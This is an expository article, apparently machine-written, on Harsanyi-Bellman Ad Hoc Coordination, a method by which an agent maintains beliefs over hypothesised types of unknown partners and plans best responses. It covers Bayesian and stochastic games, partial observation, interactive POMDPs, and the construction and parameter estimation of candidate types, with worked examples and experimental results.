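# Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination: learning how unknown agents behave while interacting with them

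## The problem of acting with agents whose behaviour is unknown

Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA) is a method for controlling an agent that interacts with others whose behaviour it does not know in advance. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot, a trading program or a person. The method comes from research on multiagent systems, the part of artificial intelligence that deals with several decision-makers in one environment, and takes most of its vocabulary from game theory.

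Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, tested the method in a grid world called level-based foraging, a simplified version of which makes a good running example. Each player and food item occupies a square and has a whole-number level. Players next to an item can load it if their levels add up to at least the item's level. A player that loads an item receives a payoff equal to the item's level, and it loses 0.01 on each step on which it loads nothing.

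A robot of level 1 is on this grid with a partner of level 2. Each has an item of level 1 close by, and an item of level 3 lies between them. The robot can load its small item alone and earn 1. If it walks to the large item instead, it earns 3 if the partner comes too and nothing otherwise. The two have never met and share no signals or plan. There are only three items, so the food would be gone before the robot could learn the partner's habits by trial and error.

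The same difficulty arises outside grid worlds. Albrecht (2015), in *Utilising Policy Types for Effective Ad Hoc Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, gives the example of a robot that helps care home residents with daily tasks. Residents do the same task in different ways, one robot may look after many of them, and it has no behavioural profile of a resident it meets for the first time. A software interface that adapts to its user faces much the same problem, since users have little patience for a machine that learns by making mistakes. Trading agents in an electronic market also lack prior agreements because their strategies are kept secret and market law may forbid them to coordinate. Albrecht argues that many multiagent learning algorithms are poorly suited to such cases, because their designers assumed that every agent runs the same algorithm or because the algorithms need long training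 even on simple tasks.

### Best responses and beliefs

A *strategy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action an agent might take. Write π_j(a_j) for the probability that the partner, agent j, takes action a_j. The *payoff* u_i(a_i, a_j) is the number that agent i, the robot, receives when it does a_i and the partner does a_j. A *best response* to the partner's strategy is any action a_i that maximises the expected payoff

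Σ_{a_j} π_j(a_j) · u_i(a_i, a_j).

Suppose the partner goes to the large item with probability p. If we ignore the small cost of walking, the robot's expected payoff is 3p for going there too and 1 for taking the small item. The large item is therefore the best response whenever p is above one third, but the robot does not know p.

It can still form a view from what the partner does. Suppose the partner is one of two kinds: a joiner, who makes for any item the two can load together, or a loner, who makes for the nearest item it can load by itself. Bayes' rule turns an observed action a into a revised probability for each kind θ:

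Pr(θ | a) = P(a | θ) · P(θ) / Σ_{θ'} P(a | θ') · P(θ').

P(θ) is the probability, before the observation, that the agent is of kind θ, and P(a | θ) is the probability that an agent of that kind would do a. Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.2 that its partner is a joiner. Going to the large item is then worth 0.6, so the small item is better. The partner now takes one step towards the large item. A joiner would do this with probability 0.9, and a loner, who sometimes wanders, with probability 0.1. The robot's belief that its partner is a joiner rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. Going to the large item is now worth about 2.1, which makes it the better choice.

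### Harsanyi's types

The partner may be making the same calculation about the robot. The partner's behaviour then depends on what it expects the robot to do, so the robot must form an expectation about that expectation, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this infinite regress for the slow progress of the theory of games with *incomplete information*, in which some players lack facts about the game, such as one another's payoffs. In his example, two firms compete on price, and neither knows exactly what the other's costs and finances are or how much the other has found out.

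Harsanyi's solution was to put everything private about a player into one variable, the player's *type*. A firm's type covers its costs, its resources and its information about its rival. Before play begins, an imagined lottery draws a type for every player from a joint probability distribution. Every player knows the lottery's odds and learns its own type, but not the others' types. The result is a *Bayesian game*. Its players technically have complete information, because they know all the rules, including the odds, and haven't seen only the full outcome of an early chance move, which ordinary game theory can handle. The construction works only if the players' private beliefs are consistent, meaning that they could all have come from one common distribution.

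The solution Harsanyi proposed in the second part of the work now goes by the name of *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*. A plain Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. With types, the condition has to hold for every type a player might have. Take two players i and j, with types θ_i and θ_j drawn from the distribution Δ. Player i knows θ_i, so the probability it gives to θ_j is the conditional one, Δ(θ_j | θ_i). A pair of strategies is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if, for each type θ_i, player i's strategy maximises

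Σ_{θ_j} Δ(θ_j | θ_i) Σ_{a_i, a_j} π_i(a_i, θ_i) · π_j(a_j, θ_j) · u_i(a_i, a_j, θ_i),

and the same holds with i and j exchanged. In words: each player best-responds to the average of what the other's types would do, weighted by how likely each type is.

In the grid example, suppose one partner in five has a weak gripper that can handle only small items, and both players know this proportion. In one equilibrium, the robot and any partner with a normal gripper go to the large item, while a weak partner takes its small one. The robot expects 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, which is more than the 1 it would get from a small item, and that partner is certain to get 3. In a second equilibrium, everyone takes a small item, because anyone who went to the large one would be there alone.

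### States, and the value of what follows

A Bayesian game in Harsanyi's form has one round of choices and no changing environment, whereas the robot has to walk several squares before it can load anything. A *stochastic game*, introduced by Shapley in *Stochastic Games* (1953), models such sequences. The game is always in some state, and all players choose actions at the same time. Each player's payoff and the probabilities of moving to each next state depend on the current state and the actions chosen. Solan and Vieille, in *Stochastic games* (2015), call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's own version was narrower than the later use of the term. It had two players with exactly opposed interests, and some chance of ending at every step whatever they did (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*).

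With several steps, an action is worth more than its immediate payoff. Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s, put this in a recursive form. For a single decision-maker, the value V(s) of being in state s satisfies

V(s) = max_a [ u(s, a) + γ Σ_{s'} T(s, a, s') · V(s') ],

where T(s, a, s') is the probability that action a leads from s to s', and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later payoffs count for less. Suppose the large item is three moves away, the partner is certain to be there, and γ is 0.9. A robot that counted only its next payoff would see no difference between walking towards the item and walking away from it, as either costs 0.01. Under Bellman's equation the walk is worth about 2.16: the payoff of 3, discounted three times, less the cost of the moves.

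The recursion also applies to stochastic games if one averages over the joint actions that the players' strategies produce, as the tutorial slides *Multiagent Learning I* explain. But computing this average requires the partner's strategy.

### The stochastic Bayesian game

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy joined the two models, taking types from Harsanyi and states from Shapley. Their *stochastic Bayesian game* has these elements:

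- A finite set of states S, with an initial state s^0 and some terminal states. On the grid, a state records where the players and the remaining items are, and the game ends when no items are left.
- Players 1 to n, each with a finite set of actions A_i. The actions of all players at one time make up the joint action a.
- For each player a type space Θ_i, which contains every behaviour the player could possibly have.
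- For each player a payoff function u_i(s, a, θ_i).
- For each player a strategy function π_i(H^t, a_i, θ_i), the probability that player i takes action a_i after the history H^t if its type is θ_i. The history is the whole sequence of states and joint actions up to time t.
- A transition function T(s, a, s').
- A type distribution Δ, which gives the probability of each assignment of types to players.

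The type space is uncountably infinite because a strategy can assign any probability between 0 and 1 to an action. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) defines Δ over a finite subset of that space so that it is an ordinary probability distribution. This subset contains the *true types*, the behaviours that can occur in the game.

One round of play then goes as follows.

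1. In state s^t, chance draws a type for every player according to Δ. Each player learns its own type only.
2. Each player chooses an action, with the probabilities that its type prescribes after the history H^t.
3. Each player receives its payoff, and the game moves to a new state s^{t+1} with probability T(s^t, a^t, s^{t+1}).

The round repeats until the game reaches a terminal state, which means the players have completed the task. If Δ is *pure*, the draw in the first step always gives the same result, so a partner who starts as a joiner remains one. If Δ is *mixed*, the partner may be a joiner in one round and a loner in the next.

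In Harsanyi's price war, "type" stood mainly for facts about a firm. Here a type is best thought of as a programme that takes in the history and outputs a probability for each available action. Because the input is the entire history and not just the current state, a type can be an agent that learns, holds a grudge, or reasons about what the robot believes. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy point out that Harsanyi's original definition already let the type fix a player's strategy as well as its payoffs, so this is mainly a change of emphasis.

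The combined model reduces to a Bayesian game when it has a single state and no terminal states. Without types, it reduces to a stochastic game, except that Shapley's players chose their actions based only on the current state.

### The ad hoc coordination problem

We control one player, i, called the *ad hoc agent*. It knows the states, the available actions, the transition probabilities and its own payoffs, and it sees every state and action during play. It does not know the other players' true types or Δ. The *ad hoc coordination problem* is to design an agent that does as well as possible without this knowledge, across a set of type distributions instead of a single one. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy score the agent on flexibility (how often it completes its task) and efficiency (its payoff per step when it does).

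Albrecht's thesis divides the problem into a semi ad hoc version, in which the agent knows the true types but not the distribution over them, and a full version, in which it knows neither. The difference matters a good deal in practice, because an agent that knows the true types only has to work out which one it is facing, while one that doesn't may be choosing among behaviours that no player in the game has.

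According to the thesis, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first called the problem "ad hoc teamwork", the term Peter Stone and co-authors had used in a 2010 challenge paper. They changed the name to "ad hoc coordination" after an anonymous reviewer pointed out that teamwork assumes identical payoffs for all agents. Ad hoc coordination does not require identical payoffs, so the other player may be a rival.

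### Why the goal is a best response and not an equilibrium

The first obstacle to having the robot play its part in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the standard game-theoretic solution for games with types, is that computing the equilibrium requires Δ, the distribution of types. Harsanyi assumes that players know this distribution, but an ad hoc agent by definition does not. Albrecht reports, from a conversation with the game theorist Reinhard Selten, that early controversy over Bayesian games centred on this assumption.

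Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game can learn to play an equilibrium if all of them keep Bayesian beliefs that rule out nothing that can happen, and plan for the long term against those beliefs. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's main objection is that these conditions must hold for every player, when nothing guarantees that a stranger keeps such beliefs, or any beliefs. Equilibrium concepts also assume perfectly rational players, and psychologists have long had evidence that people are not perfectly rational. Others working on the problem had already dropped that assumption. Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, for example, studied an agent paired with a teammate that adapts in a natural but suboptimal way in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*.

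Even among rational players, an equilibrium may be the wrong thing to aim for. The foraging example has two equilibria, one worth 2.4 to the robot and the other worth 1, so reaching an equilibrium does not guarantee a high payoff. An equilibrium also prescribes behaviour for every player, but as Albrecht and colleagues point out, the designer controls only one. If the robot plays its part in the better equilibrium while its partner follows the worse one, the robot ends up alone beside an item it cannot lift.

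In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. A player who does so expects exactly zero against any opponent. But people who try to play randomly tend to slip into patterns. If a person copies the machine's previous move, for example, the machine can win every round by always playing the move that beats its own last one. An equilibrium player forgoes these wins but is safe, whereas an opponent who works out the best responder's rule can beat it just as regularly. The case for equilibrium is therefore stronger in a game of pure conflict against a clever stranger than Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's list of objections suggests. It is weaker on the foraging grid, where the equilibrium at the large item leaves the robot with nothing if its partner fails to turn up. The equilibrium in which everybody takes a small item is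 safe, but it limits the robot to 1, even with a partner who would have joined it for 3.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy apply the equilibrium condition only to the ad hoc agent. It still maximises its expected payoff over the others' possible types, but the others need not do the same. The agent uses its own belief in place of the unknown Δ, and a long-term value in Bellman's sense in place of the immediate payoff.

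### Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination

In Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, the designer gives the agent a list of candidate behaviours, called *hypothesised types*, for each of the other players. During play, the agent compares each candidate's predictions with the player's actual actions and updates a probability over the candidates. At every step, it looks ahead through the possible continuations of the game, weights them by those probabilities, and takes the action with the highest expected long-term payoff.

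Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, then both at the University of Edinburgh, introduced Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA) in 2013, in an extended abstract for the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems in St. Paul, Minnesota. "Harsanyi" refers to the Bayesian Nash equilibrium and "Bellman" to the principle of optimality. For lay readers, Albrecht compares HBA to pigeon-holing, in which you guess a few ways a person might behave, see which one fits, and act accordingly.

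Game theorists usually specify a model and then solve it, which may be infeasible for a large game. HBA skips the solving and gives one agent a fixed procedure, which it can run once someone has listed candidate behaviours for the other agents. The drawback, which Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody can say exactly how well the agent will do. If the robot's list contains only joiners and loners, but its partner follows it around the grid, the robot's belief will still settle on the listed types.

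## Checking that a game suits the method

HBA takes the rules of the game as given and treats only the other players as unknown. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019; first presented in 2014) lists the conditions: one controlled player, known rules, and full observation of states and actions. The sets of states and actions must also be finite, and someone has to supply the candidate behaviours. The conditions support different parts of the calculation, so what goes wrong depends on which one fails.

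### Known rules and a finite game

The agent uses the transition rule and its own payoffs only when it looks ahead. It doesn't need them to update its beliefs, because the update compares each candidate's predictions with the partner's moves. A robot with a bad map can therefore be right about its partner and still choose badly. For example, if the map doesn't show an obstacle blocking the robot's path to the large item, the robot will set off to meet a willing partner there but fail to reach it.

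The agent can use a simulator in place of explicit transition probabilities. In their foraging experiments, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy gave it a simulator that returned a next state and a payoff for any joint action, and told it the level of every player and item. Without a simulator or those probabilities, the agent has to learn the rules by trial and error while also learning about its partner, which brings back the long training the method is meant to avoid.

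Finiteness matters for both halves of the method. A candidate gives a probability to each available action, but an exact value of a continuous action, such as a steering angle, has probability zero under any smooth distribution. The designer must either work with probability densities or divide the range into steps. Even a finite game can be too big to search fully. A forager has five actions, so two players have 25 joint actions, and a full three-step look-ahead covers 15,625 sequences of joint actions. With a third player, it covers almost two million. Albrecht and colleagues point out that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of players, actions and states, and that complex games usually need sampling instead of a full search.

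### One controlled player and a list of guesses

If a designer owns two robots on the grid and runs HBA separately on each, each robot treats the other as an unknown agent and has to infer behaviour that the designer could have specified in advance. If the robots can communicate, it makes more sense to treat them as one player whose action is a pair of moves. If they can't, a planner can work out a joint plan beforehand and give each robot its part.

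The candidate types can come from an expert or from a learning algorithm run on past data. HBA can run even if they are wrong, but the proofs that its belief becomes correct require every true type to be on the list. If nobody has any idea how the other agents might behave, HBA will still produce a belief that looks confident, but it will only be a ranking of arbitrary guesses.

A candidate must also return its action probabilities rather than make the random choice itself. For example, if an agent prefers action A to action B but picks at random 20 per cent of the time, its programme should return 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. If the programme makes the random choice internally, it will return 1 and 0 on most calls. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy note that the two versions describe the same behaviour, but with the second, a single B can eliminate a correct candidate under an update rule that multiplies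 probabilities.

### What the other players may be like

The formula HBA maximises contains only the ad hoc agent's payoffs. The other agents' payoffs matter only because they affect how those agents behave, which the candidates already describe. The other agents can therefore be rivals or partners, and they need not be rational.

The other players may also react to the agent, as long as it plans far enough ahead to account for their reactions. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. An agent that plans only one round ahead defects, because 5 is more than 3. With two rounds left, an agent that plans for both cooperates first, because cooperating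 and then defecting earns 8 in total (3 then 5), while defecting twice earns 6 (5 then 1).

Games of every payoff structure have served as tests:

- **Shared payoffs.** In pursuit, several predators have to surround a prey on a grid, and all of them gain when they succeed. Barrett and colleagues ran a close relative of HBA on it in 2011.
- **Mixed motives.** Level-based foraging belongs here because players need each other for the large items but each collects its own payoff. So does the Prisoner's Dilemma.
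- **Zero-sum games.** One player's gain is the other's loss, as in rock-paper-scissors and two-player poker. The agent knows its opponent's payoffs here, but that alone doesn't tell it how the opponent will play.

A repeated game with a single state, such as rock-paper-scissors or the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, can have any of these payoff structures. Only the history changes from round to round, and there is no task to complete, so efficiency is the relevant measure. Small repeated games also allow exact planning, because ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma have only about a million possible sequences.

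### When the agent sees only part of an action

Real applications violate full observation more often than any other condition. The belief update uses the probability that a candidate would take the observed action after the observed history, so it can't be computed if either the action or the history is missing. This problem can sometimes be fixed, as Gerakaris and Ramamoorthy (2019) showed for online advertising in *Learning Best Response Strategies for Agents in Ad Exchanges*.

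When someone opens a web page, its publisher can offer the advertising space for sale at a minimum price. If only one advertiser is interested, this amounts to a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The publisher sets a price r, the advertiser makes a bid b, and the space sells at price r if b is at least r. The publisher earns r from a sale, and the advertiser earns b − r. The publisher learns only whether the space sold, not the bid.

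Gerakaris and Ramamoorthy gave the publisher five candidate types of advertiser:

- one that always bids its maximum;
- one that draws each bid at random from a fixed distribution;
- one that watches prices for a while and then settles on a bid;
- one that uses UCB, an algorithm that favours actions whose average payoff is high or still uncertain;
- one that uses Q-learning, which learns the long-term value of each action by trial and error.

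The publisher cannot see the bid, so after a sale at price r it uses the probability that a candidate would bid at least r. Suppose it gives equal weight to an advertiser that always bids 1 and one that bids uniformly between 0 and 1. A sale at 0.6 has probability 1 under the first candidate and 0.4 under the second, so the belief in the first rises to 0.71. A sale at a price of zero would not have changed the publisher's beliefs, since both candidates would have bought. How much the publisher learns therefore depends on the price it sets, unlike when it can see the bids.

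If the publisher believes it is probably facing a random bidder, it switches to trying prices at random, estimating how often each one sells, and then repeatedly testing the most promising ones. This procedure uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a statistical method for data in which some values are known only to lie above or below a limit.

The simulations covered 60 days with 1,000 advertising slots a day. Gerakaris and Ramamoorthy divided each method's revenue by that of a seller who knows every bid in advance:

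| Publisher's method | Adaptive and fixed-bid advertisers | Random advertisers | Neural network | Neural network trained on several publishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the advertiser's type | 0.97 | 0.77 | – | – |
| HBA with Kaplan–Meier | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Q-learning | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| UCB | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

HBA did nearly as well as the publisher that was told the type, although in the first two columns the true type was always on HBA's list. HBA still did best against the neural networks, which were not on the list, but it is unclear how much their bidding differed from that of the five candidates. The two rival methods are also simple and start with no candidates, so part of HBA's lead comes from having a good list.

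### When the state is hidden

*Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and colleagues, 2022) builds on *Stochastic Bayesian Games for the Cybersecurity of Nuclear Power Plants* (Maccarone, 2021). It uses the stochastic Bayesian game but could not use HBA. In the 2022 paper's game, an attacker takes over one more computer at each step. An attack sets off an alert with probability p, and a false alarm occurs with probability q. The attacker scores the number of computers it holds if it quits before the defender shuts the network down, and scores nothing if the defender shuts it down first.

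The defender sees alerts but not the attacks or the infected machines. Galinkin and colleagues suggest candidate types such as nation states, criminals and insiders, but their simulation doesn't use them. HBA depends on an observed history, and here the defender has almost none, because it would shut the network down if it saw an attack, ending the game. Galinkin and colleagues instead worked out direct solutions, in which the defender shuts the network down after a fixed number of alerts, roughly the number expected by the time an attack first triggers one.

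They ran a million trials for each of 400 combinations of p and q. An attacker that knew both probabilities and saw the alert count averaged 9.47. One that knew the probabilities but couldn't see the count averaged 3.82. An attacker that knew neither, and had ten attempts to learn, averaged 2.38. Hiding the alert count thus lowered the attacker's average score by about 60 per cent. These results suggest how much can depend on the assumptions of full observation and known rules, though they don't measure how well HBA performs.

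Poker also has a hidden state, the opponent's cards, but a more manageable one. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, which first appeared in 2005, keep a belief over the opponent's possible strategies. If a hand ends with both players showing their cards, the update is the ordinary one. If someone folds, the cards stay hidden, and the probability of the opponent's betting under a strategy β becomes a sum over every set of cards D the opponent could have held:

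P(hand | β) ∝ Σ_D Π_k β(b_k | D, z_k),

where b_k is the opponent's k-th decision and z_k is the public information at that point. For example, suppose the opponent holds a king or a jack with equal probability. An honest player bets only with the king, and a bluffer bets with both. The opponent bets and we fold. The bet had probability 1 under the bluffing strategy and 0.5 under the honest one, so an even prior moves to two thirds for the bluffer. Had we called and seen a jack, we would have been certain.

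This is feasible partly because the dealer shuffles before every hand, so in Texas hold'em the opponent's hidden cards are always one of at most 1,225 possible pairs. The attacker's hidden gains, by contrast, carry over from step to step. Southey and colleagues also assume that the opponent's strategy never changes, an assumption they call unrealistic. Their practical methods sample strategies from the prior and weight them by the evidence, which produces something much like HBA's list of candidates. The agent can then respond to the weighted average, to the most probable strategy, or to one drawn at random according to the weights.

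### Beliefs about beliefs

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) gives the general treatment of hidden states, the *interactive POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models one decision-maker that receives imperfect signals about the state, with other agents represented only as noise. The decision-maker keeps a probability for each possible state and uses these probabilities to plan.

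An interactive POMDP adds a model of the other agent to the state. The model may be a fixed rule, or it may describe a rational agent with its own payoffs, senses and beliefs. Since those beliefs can be about the first agent, they can nest without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the nesting to a chosen level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world, a level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, and so on.

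In the example, two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. An agent that listens hears the growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. Agent i knows that agent j starts with no idea where the tiger is.

1. Agent i works out what j will do by solving j's own decision problem. At even odds j will listen.
2. Agent i can't hear what j hears, so it considers both cases. Agent j will now put the probability of a tiger on the left at either 0.85 or 0.15.
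3. Agent i hears a growl from the left and adjusts its belief about the tiger and about j's belief together.

After one round, i has to track four combinations, each of two tiger positions paired with each of two possible beliefs of j, and the number grows as i and j keep listening. Tracking them improves i's predictions. In one three-step version, i predicted with probability 0.97 that j would listen at the second step, while the POMDP that treated j as noise gave a probability of 0.8.

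Step 1 requires heavy computation because each model of the other agent is itself a planning problem. With M models at each level and l levels, there are on the order of M^l POMDPs to solve, so ten models and three levels already mean about a thousand. Each POMDP is hard to solve, and over an unlimited horizon no algorithm can solve every POMDP exactly. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) reduces the computation by using approximate solutions. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces it to polynomial time by assuming that the other agent plans as if it could see the state.

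HBA avoids nested beliefs by requiring full observation and leaving any reasoning about beliefs inside the candidate programmes. It uses only the action probabilities those programmes produce. If the state is visible, there is little reason to use an interactive POMDP unless the designer wants to know the other agents' beliefs.

*Bayesian Markov Games with Explicit Finite-Level Types* (Chandrasekaran, Chen and Doshi, 2016) keeps the explicit beliefs but lets players see the physical state and one another's actions. Each player's type stays private, as do facts about payoffs, such as whether a human partner dislikes working with robots. Types hold beliefs to a limited depth, in line with evidence that people reason only a few levels deep about each other. The algorithm searches for an equilibrium among all the players.

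On a three-by-three foraging grid, the level-1 equilibrium gave the two players 2.98 and 1.98 in three steps. Two HBA agents earned almost the same, 2.97 and 1.96, but took five steps. Computing the equilibrium took far longer in larger problems, at just under four hours for a game in which five players shared a communication channel over three steps. An unknown agent may also not play its part in the equilibrium. Chandrasekaran and colleagues offer the equilibrium as a point of comparison for other methods, which seems the right use for it here.

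### A checklist

HBA fits a game as it stands if the answer to every question is yes.

- Does the agent see the state and everyone's actions? If not, can the designer calculate how likely each candidate makes whatever the agent does see, and plan despite the missing information?
- Does the agent know its own payoffs, and does it have the transition rule or a simulator?
- Are the states and actions finite, and few enough to search or sample?
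- Does the designer control exactly one player?
- Can someone write down a few plausible behaviours as programmes that return action probabilities?

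## Writing down candidate behaviours and a prior

In Python, tit-for-tat makes a four-line candidate:

```
def tit_for_tat(history, slip=0.01):
    # history: (agent's move, partner's move) for each past round
    intended = history[-1][0] if history else "C"
    other = "D" if intended == "C" else "C"
    return {intended: 1 - slip, other: slip}
```

The programme copies the ad hoc agent's last move, but leaves a small probability of a different move in case the player presses the wrong key. Without that probability, one mistake would permanently rule out tit-for-tat, even for a player who was really using it.

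### Candidates from experts

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy wrote the candidates for their first experiments by hand. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, they wrote five: a player that always cooperates, tit-for-tat, a version of it that looks at the last two moves, an optimist and a pessimist. After a defection, the optimist still cooperates with a probability of at least 0.2. This probability rises with the share of its cooperative moves that the other player has reciprocated. For rock-paper-scissors, they wrote a copycat, a player that repeats its move until it loses, a player that avoids its own recent moves, and one that expects its opponent to avoid recent moves and plays the best reply.

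On the foraging grid, the candidates differ in which item they walk to. One goes to the nearest item it can see, and another to the item nearest the centre of the group. A third, much like the loner in the running example, goes to the nearest item it can load alone. A fourth, much like the joiner, picks a nearby item that it and the players it can see are strong enough to load together.

Albrecht considers it fairly simple to cover the likely behaviours in small games such as these two matrix games. It is harder on the grid, where a candidate has to handle many more situations and writing the programs becomes tedious.

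### Candidates from the rules of the game

A computer can also generate candidate behaviours from the payoffs alone. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) used three generators for games in which two players each have two actions.

**Leader-follower-trigger agents** aim for a target sequence of joint actions. Albrecht allowed sequences of one or two steps and kept those that give each player, on average, at least the payoff it could guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "both cooperate" is one such target. A leader plays its part as long as the other player does, and punishes any deviation by holding the other player's payoff as low as it can. A follower responds to a deviation by jumping to a random point in the sequence and continuing from there, without punishing. A trigger agent responds to the first deviation by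 switching permanently to its safest strategy, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect.

**Co-evolved decision trees** choose an action deterministically from the other player's last three moves. There are eight possible sequences of three moves, so even this narrow format allows 256 rules. Genetic programming, which recombines and alters the programmes that score best, evolves a separate pool of trees for each player. Each tree plays against a random sample from the other pool. Its score depends on its payoffs and on how much it differs from the other trees in its own pool. Without the second part of the score, the trees tend to become nearly identical.

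**Co-evolved neural networks** come from a similar process. Each network takes both players' last two moves and returns the probability of one action, so unlike a tree, it can describe a player who randomises.

These generators save the designer work and produce a wide range of behaviour. But they use no evidence about real players, so the list may not include people's actual habits.

### Candidates from past play

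Records of earlier games can supply that evidence. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) starts with a fixed set of teammate types and, for each teammate, picks the type that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. HBA would keep the other types too, with lower weights, which is safer when records are few and several types fit them about equally well.

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) describes other systems that recognise past teammates instead of running a written programme. PLASTIC-Policy stores the state changes from games with each past team. During a new game, it finds each team's stored state most similar to the latest state and compares what happened next in each case. AATEAM trains a neural network for each type to recognise teammates from a longer stretch of play. Both systems need a new partner to resemble a past one.

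*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model to propose many short Python programmes that could explain an agent's observed behaviour. It prompts the model to write concise code, on the principle that the shortest programme that reproduces the data explains it best. It also prompts the model to assume that the agent moves between a few internal states and acts deterministically, even if the real agent randomises. To use such a programme in HBA, a designer should add a chance of a slip, as in the tit-for-tat example, because one unexpected move would otherwise rule the programme out.

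### How many candidates to list

A longer list is more likely to contain something close to the partner's real behaviour, but HBA has to run every candidate at every step, once to update its belief and many more times to plan. With two foragers and 25 joint actions, a full three-step look-ahead needs each candidate's prediction at 651 points (1 + 25 + 625), so ten candidates require 6,510 predictions for one decision. This takes almost no time if the candidates are as simple as tit-for-tat. Albrecht also used candidates that learn about the other players and plan their own moves, and these made HBA much slower.

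Near-duplicates are the easiest candidates to drop. Suppose the list has two loners, one that wanders 10 per cent of the time and one that wanders 11 per cent. Their predicted behaviour is almost the same, so the agent would choose almost the same action against either, and including the second doubles the computation for little benefit. Albrecht and colleagues advise designers to choose types that rarely take the same action. Duplicates aren't always obvious from the code, since two evolved networks can have different weights but produce almost identical action probabilities.

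Duplicates also distort a prior that gives every candidate the same weight. With one joiner and four nearly identical loners on the list, the agent starts out 80 per cent sure that its partner is a loner.

### Types with unknown parameters

Often, candidates differ only in a number, such as how far the partner can see. Listing every value quickly becomes impractical, because three parameters with ten values each turn one type into 1,000 candidates. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, keep one copy of each type and estimate its parameters during play. After each action by the partner, the agent does the following:

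1. It selects one or more types to re-estimate.
2. It revises the parameter estimates of those types to take account of the action.
3. If a type has a memory that depends on its parameters, the agent adjusts the memory to fit the new values.
4. It updates its belief in every type, using the latest estimates.

In symbols, the last step is

P(θ | H^t) ∝ P(a^{t−1} | H^{t−1}, θ, p^t) · P(θ | H^{t−1}),

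where a^{t−1} is the partner's latest action and p^t is the current estimate for type θ.

It matters whether the agent updates its parameter estimate before or after its belief in a type. Suppose one type walks to the furthest item it can see, and the agent estimates that the partner can see three squares. One item lies two squares to the west and another six squares to the east, and the partner steps east. Under the old estimate, the type gives this step a probability of about 0.01, so the agent's belief in that type falls sharply. If the agent first raises the estimate to six squares, the probability is about 0.96. The probability under the old estimate isn't zero because Albrecht and Stone add a small probability to every action, so that a bad early estimate can't eliminate the true type.

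The third step can take a lot of computation. A Q-learning partner's table of values, for example, depends on its learning rate at every past step, so if the agent changes its estimate of that rate, it may have to rebuild the table from the start of the game.

Albrecht and Stone compared three ways to estimate the parameters. *Gradient ascent* shifts the estimate towards values that make the latest action more probable, and keeps no record of earlier actions beyond the estimate itself. *Bayesian updating* keeps a polynomial approximation of a probability distribution over the values. *Global optimisation* searches for the combination of values that best explains the whole history.

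They tested these on a foraging grid with four types, two that choose their own targets and two that follow other players. Each type had an unknown level, sight range and angle of view. They ran 500 games with two players and five items on a 10×10 grid, and 500 with three players and ten items on a 15×15 grid. The true type was always one of the four, and the agent initially considered all four equally likely.

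An agent told the true type's parameters (but not which type was true) collected all the items in 98 per cent of the small games and 79 per cent of the large ones. With fixed random parameters, it managed only 71 and 41 per cent. It often chose the wrong actions and repeated them forever, because nothing it saw exposed the mistake. The estimation methods fell between these extremes in completed games, with gradient ascent the weakest and global optimisation the strongest. Their beliefs in the small games followed a similar pattern:

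| Parameters | Seconds per update of one type | Final belief in the true type |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for the true type | – | 0.975 |
| Global optimisation, 50 points searched | – | 0.574 |
| Global optimisation, 10 points searched | about 1 | 0.482 |
| Bayesian updating | 0.05 | 0.401 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.313 |
| Random and fixed | – | 0.314 |

The agent started with a belief of 0.25 in the true type, so gradient ascent and random values barely improved on the starting belief. By the end of a game, the agent had placed more than 90 per cent of its belief, on average, on a single type under every method, so it was often nearly certain of the wrong one. Global optimisation beat Bayesian updating on completed games, even though its estimates of individual values were less accurate, because it more often found the right combination of values.

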